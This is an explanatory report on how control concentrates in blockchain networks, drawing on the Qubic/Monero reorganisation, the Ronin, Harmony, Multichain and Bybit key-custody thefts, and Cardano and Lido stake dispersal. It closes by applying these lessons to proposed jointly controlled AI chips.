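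The campaign still did damage without a majority. On 14 September, Qubic released a hidden branch that replaced 18 blocks and invalidated 117 transactions, according to ForkLog's *Monero Experiences Largest Block Reorganisation in 12 Years* (2025). Deshe approximates the chance of replacing C blocks as (α/(1 − α))^C, where α is the miner's share of the mining power. A miner with 28% has about a 0.3% chance of replacing six blocks, and even a miner with 35% has only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of replacing 18. Qubic could try hundreds of times a day, so it may have been lucky, or its share may have been higher for those few hours.

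### Why Qubic may have accepted a loss

Mining rewards may not have been Qubic's main aim. An attacker can also profit from damaging a rival currency, for example by betting on a fall in its price. But Lee and Kim found no lasting fall in Monero's price, which was only 1.0% lower on 17 October than on 1 August. QUBIC's price fell 43.2% over the same period.

Publicity is a more convincing motive. Qubic paid its miners in its own token, QUBIC, which rose by nearly 30% in the week of the announcement, so attention could help it recruit more miners. The token's price had fallen by October, which suggests that this kind of funding is fragile. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, suggested that Qubic wanted to reduce other miners' income until they joined it or gave up.

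Monero's users fought back by reconstructing Qubic's hidden blocks from its network traffic and publishing them early. Qubic first encrypted its messages, then withheld the transactions needed to rebuild a block. Its network became more centralised as it tried to keep its mining secret. Someone also flooded Qubic's systems with traffic, which sharply reduced its mining power for a time.

Deshe blames Monero's choice of a puzzle that ordinary processors can solve. Special mining machines are scarce and lose much of their value if their coin fails, so their owners have a reason to protect it. Ordinary processors are plentiful and have other uses, so their owners have less reason to do so. The counterargument is that special machines also concentrate mining, because fewer people can afford them.

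### Buying a majority of stake

Deshe's argument applies more strongly to proof of stake, because tokens have no use outside their network. An attacker can't return them after a day like rented machines, and has to sell them to buyers who know about the attack. If the attacker signed contradictory votes, slashing can destroy the tokens before they are sold.

Suppose validators on a small network have 100 million tokens at stake, worth $10 each. To hold half of the total stake, an outsider needs to buy and stake another 100 million, which costs $1 billion even if the purchases don't raise the price. If the attack halves the price, the attacker loses $500 million, compared with $9,000 in the mining example. But if tokens are worth only one cent each, the same stake costs $1 million, which is the most the attacker can lose to slashing. If programs on the network still hold $50 million in other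 currencies, an attack could be very profitable.

The price of LUNA, the staking token of the Terra network, collapsed in May 2022. Terra also had a token meant to stay at one dollar, and holders could exchange each one for a dollar's worth of new LUNA. When they lost confidence and rushed to do so, the network created trillions of LUNA, and its price fell from about $80 to a fraction of a cent in little more than a week. Staked LUNA also carried votes on the network's rules, so buying control of Terra suddenly cost almost nothing.

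Terra's validators halted the chain on 12 May. The publicly stated reason was the risk of governance attacks, which had become very cheap. The validators soon restarted the chain with software that blocked new delegations of stake, so newly bought tokens could not add to anyone's voting power, then halted it again within a day. The token price no longer protected the chain, so the validators had decided for themselves whose stake should count, much as Steem's producers had done when they froze Steemit's tokens. No takeover attempt is known, so the halt shows how seriously the validators took the risk but not whether an attack would have worked.

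An attacker might also copy Qubic and pay to use other people's stake. A third of Ethereum's stake, worth $30 billion, earned about 384,000 ETH a year at the September 2026 yield. A staking pool that added a 10% bonus to those rewards to gain control of the stake would pay about 38,000 ETH, or $80 million, a year. If the stake were slashed, the pool's customers would bear most of the losses.

Such a campaign would be slower and less certain than Qubic's. Miners can change pools in minutes, but new stake on Ethereum may wait weeks in a queue, which would give others time to react. A 10% bonus adds only about a quarter of a percentage point to the yield, and many customers ignore differences that small. They would have more reason to leave if they suspected the pool might get their deposits slashed.

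### Attacks that nobody recorded

The attack on Neutron in September 2026 is the closest recent case of an outsider buying control of a small proof-of-stake network. The attacker only had to win a vote on a proposal, not hold a majority of the power to make blocks. Justin Sun's side also took over Steem by winning a vote. Neither case shows whether slashing would deter someone who had bought enough stake to rewrite the chain.

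Slashing may explain why no such case is on record, but there are other explanations. A thief may find it easier to exploit a faulty program or win a poorly attended vote. On some small networks the founders hold so many tokens that nobody else could buy a majority, and if they abused their majority, it might look like ordinary management.

Majority attacks are also easy to miss. *51% Attacks*, from MIT's Digital Currency Initiative, explains that nobody can detect an attack later unless someone observed it at the time, because the discarded branch disappears. The group's tracker had found 18 double spends on four currencies by February 2020, but it monitored only proof-of-work networks. Failed attacks are even harder to count, because an attacker has no reason to publish a secret branch that never overtakes the public one. The known cases therefore can't show how often attacks succeed.

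The people involved may also have reasons to deny an attack or exaggerate it. Ethereum Classic's developers rejected Coinbase's report in January 2019, according to ESJ's *Coinbase, Bitfly Say Reorganizations Detected on Ethereum Classic's Blockchain* (2019). Coinbase had found 88,500 ETC in double spends by then and later raised its count to 219,500. Qubic had an incentive to exaggerate and announced a majority that it almost certainly didn't have.

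The known cases are also biased toward networks that survived. After an attack, exchanges may drop a coin, and the coin's users may stop running the software that stores its history. Researchers can still study Bitcoin Gold and Ethereum Classic because both outlived their attacks, but a network that collapsed may have left no record. The known cases therefore probably understate both the number of attacks and the harm to the smallest networks.

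These gaps matter less for Ethereum, where thousands of people keep copies of the ledger and a validator that signs contradictory votes leaves proof of its offence. On a small proof-of-stake network with few independent observers, the lack of reported majority attacks is only weak evidence that none took place.

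## How did shared bridge keys end up with one party?

An attacker may not need a majority of the stake or mining power to steal the money on a small network, because much of that money may depend on a bridge that a few keys control. The Ronin, Harmony and Multichain bridges each divided control among 5 to 21 key holders, but at each one, a single company or person stored or could use enough of the keys to take everything.

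### What a bridge's keys control

A bridge moves value between blockchains that cannot read each other's ledgers. In the Singapore High Court judgment *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another*, Mohamed Faizal (2024) compares the process to an IOU. An owner locks 10 ETH with the bridge on Ethereum, and the bridge issues 10 "wrapped" ETH on the other chain, where people can trade them. Whoever returns the wrapped tokens gets the original 10 ETH.

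Before a bridge releases tokens on Ethereum, someone has to confirm that the wrapped tokens have been returned. Many bridges give this job to a small group that watches both chains, and at least k of its n members must sign each release. The group is usually small because its members must keep up with both chains, and slow ones can delay withdrawals. The proposed groups of approvers for AI chips are much closer in size to these groups than to Ethereum's hundreds of thousands of validators.

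A bridge's signers can spend other people's money, which Ethereum's validators cannot do. The signers' signatures count as the owner's on Ethereum, so they can release every coin the bridge holds. If they do, the wrapped tokens no longer have anything backing them. In the Singapore case, wrapped tokens worth $61,829.70 the day before Multichain's loss were worth $3,209.12 ten weeks later.

The table includes Bybit, an exchange that protected its own ether with a similar rule.

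| Case | Approvals needed | Stated key holders | Actual control | How long the gap existed | Loss (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, March 2022 | 5 of 9 | Sky Mavis (4), Axie DAO (1), others (4) | Sky Mavis could use 5 | About 4 months | About 620 million |
| Harmony, June 2022 | 2 of 5 | Five trusted parties | Harmony stored the keys | At least 2 months | About 100 million |
| Multichain, July 2023 | 11 of 21 | Various organisations and people | The chief executive's cloud account | Unknown | 127 to 237 million |
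| Bybit, February 2025 | At least 3 | Bybit's signers | The same signers, all using one interface | Unknown | About 1.46 billion |

### Ronin's forgotten permission

The company Sky Mavis built the Ronin blockchain for its game Axie Infinity. It ran four of the nine validators that guarded the bridge, so it formally needed another party's signature to reach the required five. In November 2021 it was struggling with heavy traffic and asked for help from Axie DAO, a separate organisation that ran another validator. Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign transactions on its behalf. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission.

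On 23 March 2022, an attacker with access to Sky Mavis's systems used all five signatures to take 173,600 ETH and 25.5 million USDC, a token tied to the dollar. Blockworks' *Sky Mavis’ Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M* valued the loss at roughly $625 million. Sky Mavis had had access to a fifth signature for about four months, although it didn't need it for most of that time.

Anyone could see the two withdrawals on Ethereum's public ledger, but Sky Mavis did not notice them until six days later, after a user could not withdraw 5,000 ETH. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the company had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. Sky Mavis promised to repay users, partly with money from a $150 million funding round.

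Sky Mavis blamed the theft on the small number of validators. It soon increased the number to 11 and planned to reach 21 within three months. Adding validators would help only if other parties ran the new ones independently.

### How shared custody changes the odds

Suppose that each of nine keys has a 5% chance of falling to an attacker, independently of the others. The chance that at least five fall is

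Σ from j = 5 to 9 of C(9, j) × 0.05ʲ × 0.95⁹⁻ʲ = 0.0033%

where C(9, j) is the number of ways to choose j keys from nine. Now suppose that one custodian guards four of the keys and has the same 5% chance of failing. An attacker who gets past the custodian needs only one of the other five keys, so the chance is

0.05 × (1 − 0.95⁵) + 0.95 × 0.05⁵ = 1.13%

The second term covers the very unlikely case in which the custodian holds out but all five of the other keys fall.

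| Arrangement of nine keys | Keys needed | Chance that enough fall |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 5 | 0.0033%, or 1 in 30,000 |
| Four with one custodian | 5 | 1.13%, or 1 in 88 |
| Five with one custodian | 5 | 5%, or 1 in 20 |
| Five with one custodian | 8 | 0.0024%, or 1 in 42,000 |

Sharing a custodian for four keys makes the theft about 340 times as likely. The 5% is only an illustration, and a specialist custodian might guard keys better than most people. But the shared custodian's chance of failing would have to be about 0.015% for the arrangement to be as safe as using separate custodians. Even keys with separate custodians may not be fully independent, because the same attacker can target all of them. The FBI attributed the Ronin theft to the Lazarus Group, a team of hackers that works for North Korea.

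The last row shows why Sky Mavis's first response made sense. It raised the threshold from five to eight, which in this example makes up for five shared keys. However, with the higher threshold, two missing validators can freeze the bridge. If each validator is offline 5% of the time, independently of the others, the bridge is frozen 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.0033% under the old threshold. Sky Mavis had originally chosen five because some validators were failing to keep up with the chain. The new threshold also let Sky Mavis block every withdrawal with its own four validators, which it could not do before.

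### Harmony's low threshold

On 23 June 2022, an attacker took about $100 million from the Harmony blockchain's Horizon bridge, which connected Ethereum with Binance's chain. Ducklin reports in *Harmony blockchain loses nearly $100M due to hacked private keys* that two of five trusted parties had to sign. Fortune (2022) mentions four wallets instead of five parties, but agrees that two approvals were enough.

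Each key was split into two parts stored in different places, so stealing one should have taken two separate thefts. But Crypto News Australia's *Harmony Protocol’s Multi-Sig Wallet Compromised in $100 Million Heist* reports that Harmony's founder, Stephen Tse, said Harmony had encrypted and stored the keys itself, which means the five signers shared a custodian. Ducklin pointed out that days after the theft, Harmony had not said whether the two keys were compromised for the same reason.

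Harmony's two-of-five threshold would have been weak even if five independent parties had held the keys. If each key has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least two of five are compromised is 2.3%, about 680 times the chance that at least five of nine are. Harmony later required four of the five parties to sign. With independent keys, this would reduce the chance to 0.003%. But if one failure at the custodian exposed every key, and that failure had a 5% chance of happening, the chance would still be 5%.

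An investor known as Apedev had publicly questioned the security of Harmony's bridge in April, before the theft, according to The Defiant's *Harmony Hit by $100M Hack in Latest Exploit of Cross-Chain Bridges*. Security Affairs reported that the FBI later attributed this theft to the Lazarus Group too.

### Multichain's 21 shares and one account

Multichain launched in July 2020 as Anyswap. It divided its keys into shares and said that 21 separate computers, or nodes, held them. At least 11 nodes had to cooperate to sign, which they could do without putting the whole key together. The Fantom Foundation, which runs a blockchain that relied heavily on the bridge, told the Singapore court that Multichain's user agreement had promised nodes "incapable of one-person control".

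Chinese police detained Multichain's chief executive, Zhaojun, on 21 May 2023. In a statement that Binance reposted, the remaining team said it then contacted the node operators and learned that they no longer had access to their servers. The servers all ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which nobody else on the team could log into. Some users' transfers were stuck within three days of his detention, even though blocking the bridge was supposed to take 11 nodes.

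More than $127 million left the bridge on 7 July, according to the court's judgment. The team said it did not know who had moved the money. Two days later, Zhaojun's sister transferred most of what remained to her own wallets. The team described this as an attempt to protect the money. Police detained her on 13 July, and Multichain closed. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China* puts the 7 July outflow at $130 million and the sister's transfer at about $107 million. The Fantom Foundation estimates the total loss at more than $210 million.

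The court did not establish who controlled the keys. Multichain never defended the case, so Fantom won by default, and the judge stressed that the facts in the judgment were mainly Fantom's assertions. The best evidence is the Multichain team's statement. The team had a reason to blame its absent chief executive, but it was also admitting that its promise to users had been false. It didn't say when the servers came under his account, only that he had controlled the project's operating funds and investors' money from the start.

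Outside reviewers had come close to finding the problem a few months earlier. Lavi_54 and dabar_90 examined Multichain for the exchange Curve in *Cross-Chain Gauges & Ecosystem Assessment*. They noted that members of Multichain's team ran many of the nodes, and that the network had already moved users' deposits without permission, which showed how much influence the team had. They could find only about $65 million in reserve for the dollar token DAI, against about $117 million in circulation. Multichain said it owned most of the difference.

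The reviewers still concluded that no single entity could take users' money, because 11 of the 21 nodes would have to collude. They had counted the nodes and partly checked who ran them, but ownership of the server account proved decisive. They were more cautious in their advice, supporting Curve's policy of sending only its weekly rewards through the bridge.

An outsider would have struggled to find that account. Multichain published a list of its nodes, and several firms had audited its contracts and cryptography, but neither a list nor a code audit shows who can log in to a server. The ledger doesn't help either, because the nodes' joint signature looks like an ordinary signature from one key. After the Ronin theft, by contrast, Sky Mavis could match the signatures on the withdrawals to five validators.

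### Bybit's separate signers and shared screen

Bybit's signers had their own keys and used them separately, so the exchange avoided the weakness that the three bridges shared. It still lost 401,347 ETH and other assets on 21 February 2025, a loss that *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, puts at $1.46 billion. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that at least three signers had to approve a transfer. The signers all prepared and viewed transfers through the same interface, Safe{Wallet}. An attacker altered it so that they saw an ordinary transfer while approving a different one.

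Bybit (2025) said investigators had found no sign of a break-in to its own systems. In a statement published by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025), the wallet's developers accepted that the attack had come through one of their machines, but said the contracts that checked the signatures had no known flaw. The two companies could have blamed each other, so their agreement on where the attack began is fairly strong evidence.

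It is less clear why none of the signers noticed. Changpeng Zhao, the former head of Binance, asked how the attacker also got past the check on each signer's separate signing device, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. He wondered whether the signers could not read what they approved or did not check it properly.

If three people check a transfer independently and each misses 5% of forgeries, all three will miss a forgery about once in 8,000 attempts. If they all rely on the same screen, they may all miss it once in 20. Giving the keys to more people would not have helped unless at least one of them had checked the transfer in a different way.

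### The bridges that did not fail

These thefts can't show how often shared keys end up under one party's control, because operators of bridges with sound custody have no reason to publish incident reports. Estimating the rate requires a count of all shared-key arrangements, including those that never failed, and nobody seems to have published a reliable one. Insurance Journal's *Hackers Steal $100 Million by Exploiting Crypto’s Weak Link* (2022) observed that it was often unclear how bridges safeguarded funds.

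Even with a complete list, the failure rate would depend on what was counted. Multichain alone had nearly 3,000 token bridges across more than 80 blockchains, but the same network of nodes secured them. Three failures would be 10% of 30 key groups but only 0.1% of 3,000 bridges. The count would also need to include how long each arrangement had been running, because a bridge that has run safely for five years is stronger evidence than one that opened last month.

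Bridges that have never lost money may also have hidden weaknesses. Ronin's bridge worked normally for months while Sky Mavis could obtain a fifth signature, and an investigator surveying bridges in February 2022 would probably have judged it sound. To find such weaknesses, an investigator would have to ask who stores each key, who can log in to the servers, which old permissions remain open and how signers check what they approve.

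Some working systems publish part of this information. NEAR One's *NEAR MPC* describes a network that splits keys among several operators and lists the operators on a public page. The network's hardware can prove which program a node is running, but not whether two operators have the same owner. Wanchain requires 17 of 25 nodes to approve a transfer and re-elects the nodes every month. Regular elections could remove an operator before an old permission becomes dangerous, but they would not stop one company from winning several seats under different names.

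## Which measures have kept stake dispersed?

None of the main measures has clearly kept stake spread among independent operators. Cardano's limit on pool rewards has kept pools small, but many operators responded by running several. Lido's token holders refused to limit the pool's size, though they later let its customers delay the token holders' decisions. On Ethereum, penalties and split keys give operators reasons to avoid failing together, but do little to stop one company from running many validators.

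### Cardano's limit on pool rewards

Owners of ADA, Cardano's token, can assign it to a stake pool, whose operator makes blocks on their behalf. A pool's rewards grow with its stake only up to a saturation point, which is the supply of ADA divided by k, the target number of pools. *Where stake concentrates across the pool population* (Henin, 2026) gives this point as 77 million ADA when k is 500.

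The table assumes a yield of 2.3% a year and ignores fees.

| Arrangement | Stake that earns rewards (million ADA) | Yearly reward (million ADA) | Owners' yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pool with 77 million ADA | 77 | 1.77 | 2.3% |
| One pool with 154 million ADA | 77 | 1.77 | 1.15% |
| Two pools with 77 million ADA each | 154 | 3.54 | 2.3% |

Owners in the oversized pool can double their yield by moving to another operator's pool. But the oversized pool's operator can open a second pool and offer them the same yield.

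The scheme's designers foresaw this and added a bonus for the operator's own stake in a pool, called the pledge. In the design by Brünjes, Kiayias and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Sharing Schemes for Stake Pools*, a full pool's reward is proportional to

σ + αλ

where σ is the pool's share of all stake, λ is the share that the operator pledges, and α sets the strength of the bonus. An operator with several pools has to divide its tokens among them, so each pool earns a smaller bonus and has less to offer other owners.

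Brünjes and colleagues proved that this game has an equilibrium with exactly k pools of equal size, run by the operators with the best combination of low costs and large pledges. The result assumes that owners choose pools by what each pool will pay once it is full.

Blockchain Technology Lab's *Pool Splitting Behaviour and Equilibrium Properties in Cardano's Rewards Scheme* (2022) simulated 1,000 owners who could each run more than one pool, with a target of ten pools. The parameter α sets the size of the bonus for pledging tokens to a pool. With α at 0.3, Cardano's setting, ten separate operators ran the ten pools. With α at 0.003, one operator ran half of them. A stronger bonus prevents splitting but favours rich operators, because people with few tokens can't pledge enough to compete.

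### What pool operators did

In December 2020, Cardano raised k, its target number of stake pools, from 150 to 500. IOG, the company that developed the network, said in *Parameters and decentralization* that this would lower the saturation point, above which a pool's rewards stop growing, from 210 million to 64 million ADA and affect more than 100 of the largest pools. *On-Chain Analysis of Network Decentralization in Cardano Post-k Adjustment*, by Yamada, Toyoda and colleagues, found that the number of pools needed for a majority of the stake rose from about 50 to about 180. The number was still around that level in 2025.

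Nearly all of this rise follows arithmetically from the lower saturation point. If the total stake is 22 billion ADA and no pool exceeds the saturation point, a majority takes at least 53 pools under the old limit and 172 under the new one, even if one company runs every pool.

Henin (2026), in *The four game player populations of Cardano's reward pipeline*, counted operators instead, linking pools by their shared servers, websites, names and public statements. In April 2026, 71 operators each ran at least two pools large enough to make blocks reliably. Together they held 74% of the stake in pools of that size, and Coinbase alone ran 41 pools. The ten largest operators held 39.1% of the stake and the 48 largest held 68.7%. These figures imply that between 15 and 24 operators together held a majority, so the number of pools greatly overstates how many operators it took to reach one.

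Single-pool operators' share of stake rose from 35.6% in early 2021 to 39.1% that autumn, which fits IOG's later account that some large pools had stopped competing for the public's stake. By April 2026, their share had fallen to 24.4%. The actual decline may be smaller, because Henin identified operators from recent information and may have counted some groups that closed earlier as independent pools.

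The share of stake held by operators with more than 20 pools also fell, from about 28% in late 2021 to 22% in 2026, while groups of 11 to 20 pools grew. Power on Cardano therefore shifted from the smallest and largest operators towards medium-sized groups.

IOG had planned to raise k, the target number of pools, to 1,000 in March 2021 but postponed the change. IOG's *Staking parameters and network optimization*, written around October 2022, predicted that exchanges and other private operators, with about 35% of the stake, would respond by splitting their pools, adding about 150 pools without giving any stake to other operators. The target was still 500 in 2026.

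### Why the pledge bonus was too weak

At Cardano's settings, an operator that pledges 10% of a full pool's stake raises the pool's reward by 3%. Suppose an operator has 7.7 million ADA, enough for that pledge, and a full pool without a pledge yields 2.3%. If the operator pledges all its ADA to one full pool, that pool yields 2.37% before fees. If it splits the ADA between two full pools, each yields 2.33%. Token owners who delegate to the operator then earn about 0.03 percentage points less, but the operator can charge fees on twice as much stake.

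Owners in the Lab's simulation would notice such a difference, because they always look for the pool that will pay them most. Cardano's actual owners don't seem to choose pools this way. Henin found that half of those who switched pools moved to one with practically the same yield, and that about as many moved to cheaper pools as to more expensive ones. If they had any preference, it was for larger pools.

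Many large operators also have no tokens of their own to pledge. Ten exchanges and institutional staking companies held about a third of the stake, but the tokens belonged to their customers. Others had tokens but chose not to pledge them. They had little incentive to, since the bonus adds at most 0.68% a year to the return on pledged tokens. Henin found that 42 of the 48 operators with enough stake to fill at least one pool pledged less than 2%.

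A proposed change called CIP-0050 would pay rewards on no more than 100 times an operator's pledge. Henin (2026) explains that dividing a pledge among more pools would leave the operator's total limit unchanged. The rule would therefore make splitting pointless, but a company with enough money could still grow. For example, an exchange with 1 billion ADA of customers' stake could keep its rewards by pledging 10 million ADA, which costs 2.5 million dollars at 25 cents per ADA.

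### Lido's vote on its own size

In 2022, when Lido had nearly a third of Ethereum's stake, its token holders voted on whether the pool should limit its growth. Supporters of a limit had suggested figures from 15% to 33%. The table shows how many parties would need to cooperate if every party stayed within the limit.

| Limit for each party | Parties needed to stop finality | Parties needed to finalise alone |
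|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3 | 5 |
| 22% | 2 | 4 |
| 33% | 2 | 3 |

The popular figure of 22% would therefore have prevented three parties from finalising blocks on their own, but two could still have stopped finality.

Supporters of a limit feared that LDO holders could force the pool's operators to act together, for example by threatening to remove any that refused to censor transactions. Lido's grants programme paid a contributor called Sacha to summarise the arguments on both sides, and Shapovalov published the summary in *Should Lido on Ethereum be limited to some fixed % of stake?* Some supporters wanted only a temporary limit, until customers could withdraw their ether and competitors had a fair chance. Vitalik Buterin suggested that any pool with more than 15% should keep raising its fee until its share fell.

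Opponents of a limit mainly argued that exchanges would take whatever Lido gave up. Rocket Pool, the more decentralised alternative, had room for only about three days of Lido's new deposits, and Coinbase and other rivals were not obliged to limit themselves in return. One supporter, Ryan Berckmans, replied that Lido could reverse a limit later, and that sharing the market with a Coinbase token would be healthier than a monopoly.

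LDO holders voted from 24 June to 1 July 2022 on whether to limit Lido's growth. The Defiant's *Lido Voters Reject Limiting Growth In Key Move For Eth2* reported after four days that more than 99% of the votes opposed a limit, and Bankless later confirmed that voters had overwhelmingly rejected it. The result mostly reflects the views of large investors, because the top 100 wallets held about 95% of LDO. These investors also had a financial reason to vote no, since a smaller pool would collect less in fees.

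Lido's share fell to about a fifth by mid-2026 anyway, mainly because other stakers grew faster. According to the trackers, the three largest exchanges also lost share between 2023 and 2026, which weakens the argument that exchanges would inevitably fill the gap. But it doesn't show what would have happened in 2022, when competitors were smaller and nobody could withdraw.

IOG is a rare example of a large operator limiting itself. In 2020 it promised to retire all but one of its public Cardano pools. In 2026 it still owned 34 pools, but only one had enough stake to make blocks reliably. IOG had more reason than most to do this, since its business depended on Cardano's reputation. As Ryan West, an analyst at Blockworks, argued about Lido, a network has a design flaw if people have to beg its largest participants to limit themselves.

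### A veto for Lido's customers

Lido instead limited what LDO holders could do with the pool. In 2022, 5% of all LDO was enough for a valid vote, so someone with about $56 million of LDO could have passed a proposal if few others voted. Lido held nearly $10 billion of ether at the time. It later added a final voting period in which holders can only object, which makes a last-minute takeover harder.

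Lido's dual-governance system gives customers, who hold stETH, a further check. After LDO holders approve a proposal, stETH holders who object can lock their tokens in a contract. Locking more than 1% of all stETH delays the decision. Runtime Verification, a firm Lido hired to review the design, explains that if enough holders join, they freeze most of Lido's governance until LDO holders cancel the proposal or the objectors withdraw their ether.

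LDO holders approved dual governance in June 2025. The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power* reported 53.6 million LDO in favour and just 1.18 LDO against when the main phase of voting ended. Turnout was slightly above the required 50 million.

In June 2026, 1% of Lido's stake was about 86,000 ETH, or 178 million dollars at the November price. One large holder or many small ones could lock that much without spending it. But if most holders have lent their stETH or keep it with a custodian, they may struggle to respond in time.

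Dual governance makes slow capture of Lido harder and so weakens the case for counting it as a single party. It doesn't reduce Lido's stake and could attract more. According to Blockworks' *Lido gears up for Dual Governance*, the team expected the extra protection to encourage institutions to use stETH. But Lido's share kept falling over the following year.

### Penalties for failing together

Ethereum's main slashing penalty takes more from each operator when several fail together. Suppose a software bug made all the validators of an operator with 1% of the September 2026 stake (438,000 ETH) sign contradictory votes. The operator would lose 13,140 ETH if nobody else made the same mistake, but 131,400 ETH if nine more operators of the same size ran the same faulty software and made it within the same few weeks.

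A company can't escape this penalty by dividing its validators among several names, because the formula depends only on how much stake is slashed and when. Unlike a limit on each operator's size, the penalty works without anyone knowing who owns the validators.

The penalty is still a weak reason to stay small. If an operator with 1% of the stake has a one-in-1,000 chance each year that all its validators are slashed while no other operator's are, its expected loss is 0.003% of its stake a year. By comparison, a large operator's yield was more than one percentage point higher than a single validator's under the earlier cost assumptions. A pool's customers also bear much of the loss, and few are likely to compare operators by such a remote risk.

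There is little direct evidence that the penalty has changed operators' behaviour. In 2022, Lido said that none of its operators had more than 2% of Ethereum's stake and that it wanted to reduce the maximum to 1%. That policy limits the damage from one operator's mistake, but Lido may also have chosen it to satisfy its critics.

Many operators still share equipment across pools. *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators* (2024) found that some operators ran validators for different staking pools from the same nodes, and that some nodes hosted thousands of validators. If a shared node fails, validators in several supposedly separate pools go offline together, which slashing doesn't punish.

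### Splitting one validator's key

Distributed validator technology (DVT) divides a validator's signing key among several machines, a set number of which must cooperate to sign. When any three of four machines can sign, one can fail without stopping the validator. If each machine is offline 1% of the time, independently of the others, the validator is offline 0.06% of the time. DVT can also prevent the duplicate-key mistakes that cause most slashings.

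Using four machines improves reliability even if one company owns them all, but it disperses control only if the machines belong to different parties. If four independent companies each owned one, no company could cast a vote alone, and any two could block one. If a single company owned all four, its management or a court could still direct every machine.

Lido's 2025 guidelines for professional operators cover distributed validator technology (DVT) run by a single company. Ignas, a representative of LDO holders, supported the guidelines in *Ignas Delegate Thread* because they reduce the risk of relying on one server. These operators run about 88% of Lido's stake, so all of that share could move to DVT without adding any independent decision-makers.

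Lido's Simple DVT module divides keys among separate operators. But even if all of Lido's stake outside the professional group were split this way, that would be only about 2.5% of Ethereum's stake in 2026. Lido also caps the part of its pool open to community operators, and a proposal listed by Goverland would raise that cap from 2% to 3% of Lido's stake. There seems to be no reliable public count of how much of Ethereum's stake is split between independent companies rather than among one company's own machines.

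### Fewer and larger validators

In 2025, Ethereum's Pectra upgrade raised the maximum balance that counts towards a validator's vote from 32 to 2,048 ETH. An operator can now merge 64 validators of 32 ETH each into one. Merging reduces the number of messages on the network but doesn't change the operator's voting power.

Lido's July 2026 upgrade also lets it run its stake with fewer validators. Its 8.6 million ETH would need about 269,000 validators at 32 ETH each, but only about 4,200 at 2,048 ETH each. The companies running them could stay the same. The cost of an accident may change, however, because a mistake with one key can now affect 2,048 ETH.

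### What the ledger cannot identify

Rules that limit size depend on knowing which keys have the same owner, but a ledger records only the keys. When Henin looked only for shared owner keys among Cardano's larger pools, he found four groups with a total of eight pools. Evidence from outside the ledger revealed 85 groups with 660 registered pools. Even these figures are minimums, because an operator that uses separate servers and names for each pool may go undetected.

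A 15% limit on staking pools on Ethereum would have the same weakness. A pool that reached the limit could open a second pool under another name and hire the same operators. A limit on operators instead would miss a different kind of shared control. Grandjean and colleagues point out that validators in one pool share incentives and points of failure even when separate companies run them.

A network could require operators to prove their identity, which would make hidden groups harder to maintain. But someone would have to check the documents, decide when two companies count as one, and refuse applicants. Whoever did this would control who becomes a validator, as the managers of BNB and Ronin already do.

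## How far do these lessons apply to jointly controlled AI chips?

Nobody seems to have built an AI chip whose rules several governments must approve, so the blockchain record can only help judge proposed designs. It is most useful for examining who stores the keys, who makes the hardware and who can stop the system by refusing to sign. The evidence on vote buying, which drove much of the concentration on blockchains, is less useful because governments named in a treaty would not sell their votes on an exchange.

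### Licences, signed rules and shared approval

AI chips are processors built to train and run AI models. The most capable models need many thousands of these chips, which few companies can make, so anyone who controlled what the chips do could control much of AI development.

One proposal is to make chips run only with a licence, a signed message that permits a certain amount of use. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes thousands of small circuits spread across each chip, each of which checks the signature independently. A fresh random number stops the owner from reusing an old licence. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, puts each circuit at about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100 chip. When the licence ran out, the circuits would introduce faults that made the chip useless. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled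 Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that permission has to expire because a chip's owner could prevent the chip from receiving an order to stop.

Signed rules would allow finer control. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposal to seal each AI chip in a protective enclosure with a second processor that checks its work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls this second processor the guarantee processor. It might, for example, block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety tests. It would accept new rules only if enough of the parties on its list had signed them.

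Governments could also approve large training runs one at a time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests dividing the "start switch" among several parties through digital votes and vetoes, and compares this to the electronic locks on nuclear weapons. It describes the idea as speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. An earlier version appeared in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), in a hypothetical case where two research institutes give each other some control over their use of a new technology so that neither has to fear the other's risk-taking.

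Each proposal needs a decision about how many parties must sign, because that also determines how many could stop the chips by refusing.

### What exists in late 2026

Today's chips already check signatures, which is a useful foundation for joint control, but each manufacturer alone holds the keys and decides what to sign. According to Ansari, the H100 starts only with signed firmware, its built-in low-level software, and can prove to an outsider which firmware it is running. Intel has sold a product that unlocks processor features by licence.

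Ansari sorted 20 ways of governing AI through hardware into four levels of readiness. In April 2026, shared approval of training runs was at the lowest level, "speculative", and had no prototype. It was unclear who would choose the parties, how they would manage their keys, or what would happen if one did not respond. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) had described flexHEGs as conceptual and recommended working on simpler licences in parallel.

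American legislation is moving towards tracking chips rather than sharing control of them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported that the bill would require checks on chips' locations and make manufacturers report suspected smuggling. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that in early December congressional leaders cleared it and two related bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

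Even if the Chip Security Act becomes law, it may not require new hardware. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to require some mechanism for detecting diverted chips, and periodic audits would qualify. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects to audits because operators could move chips before an inspector arrived.

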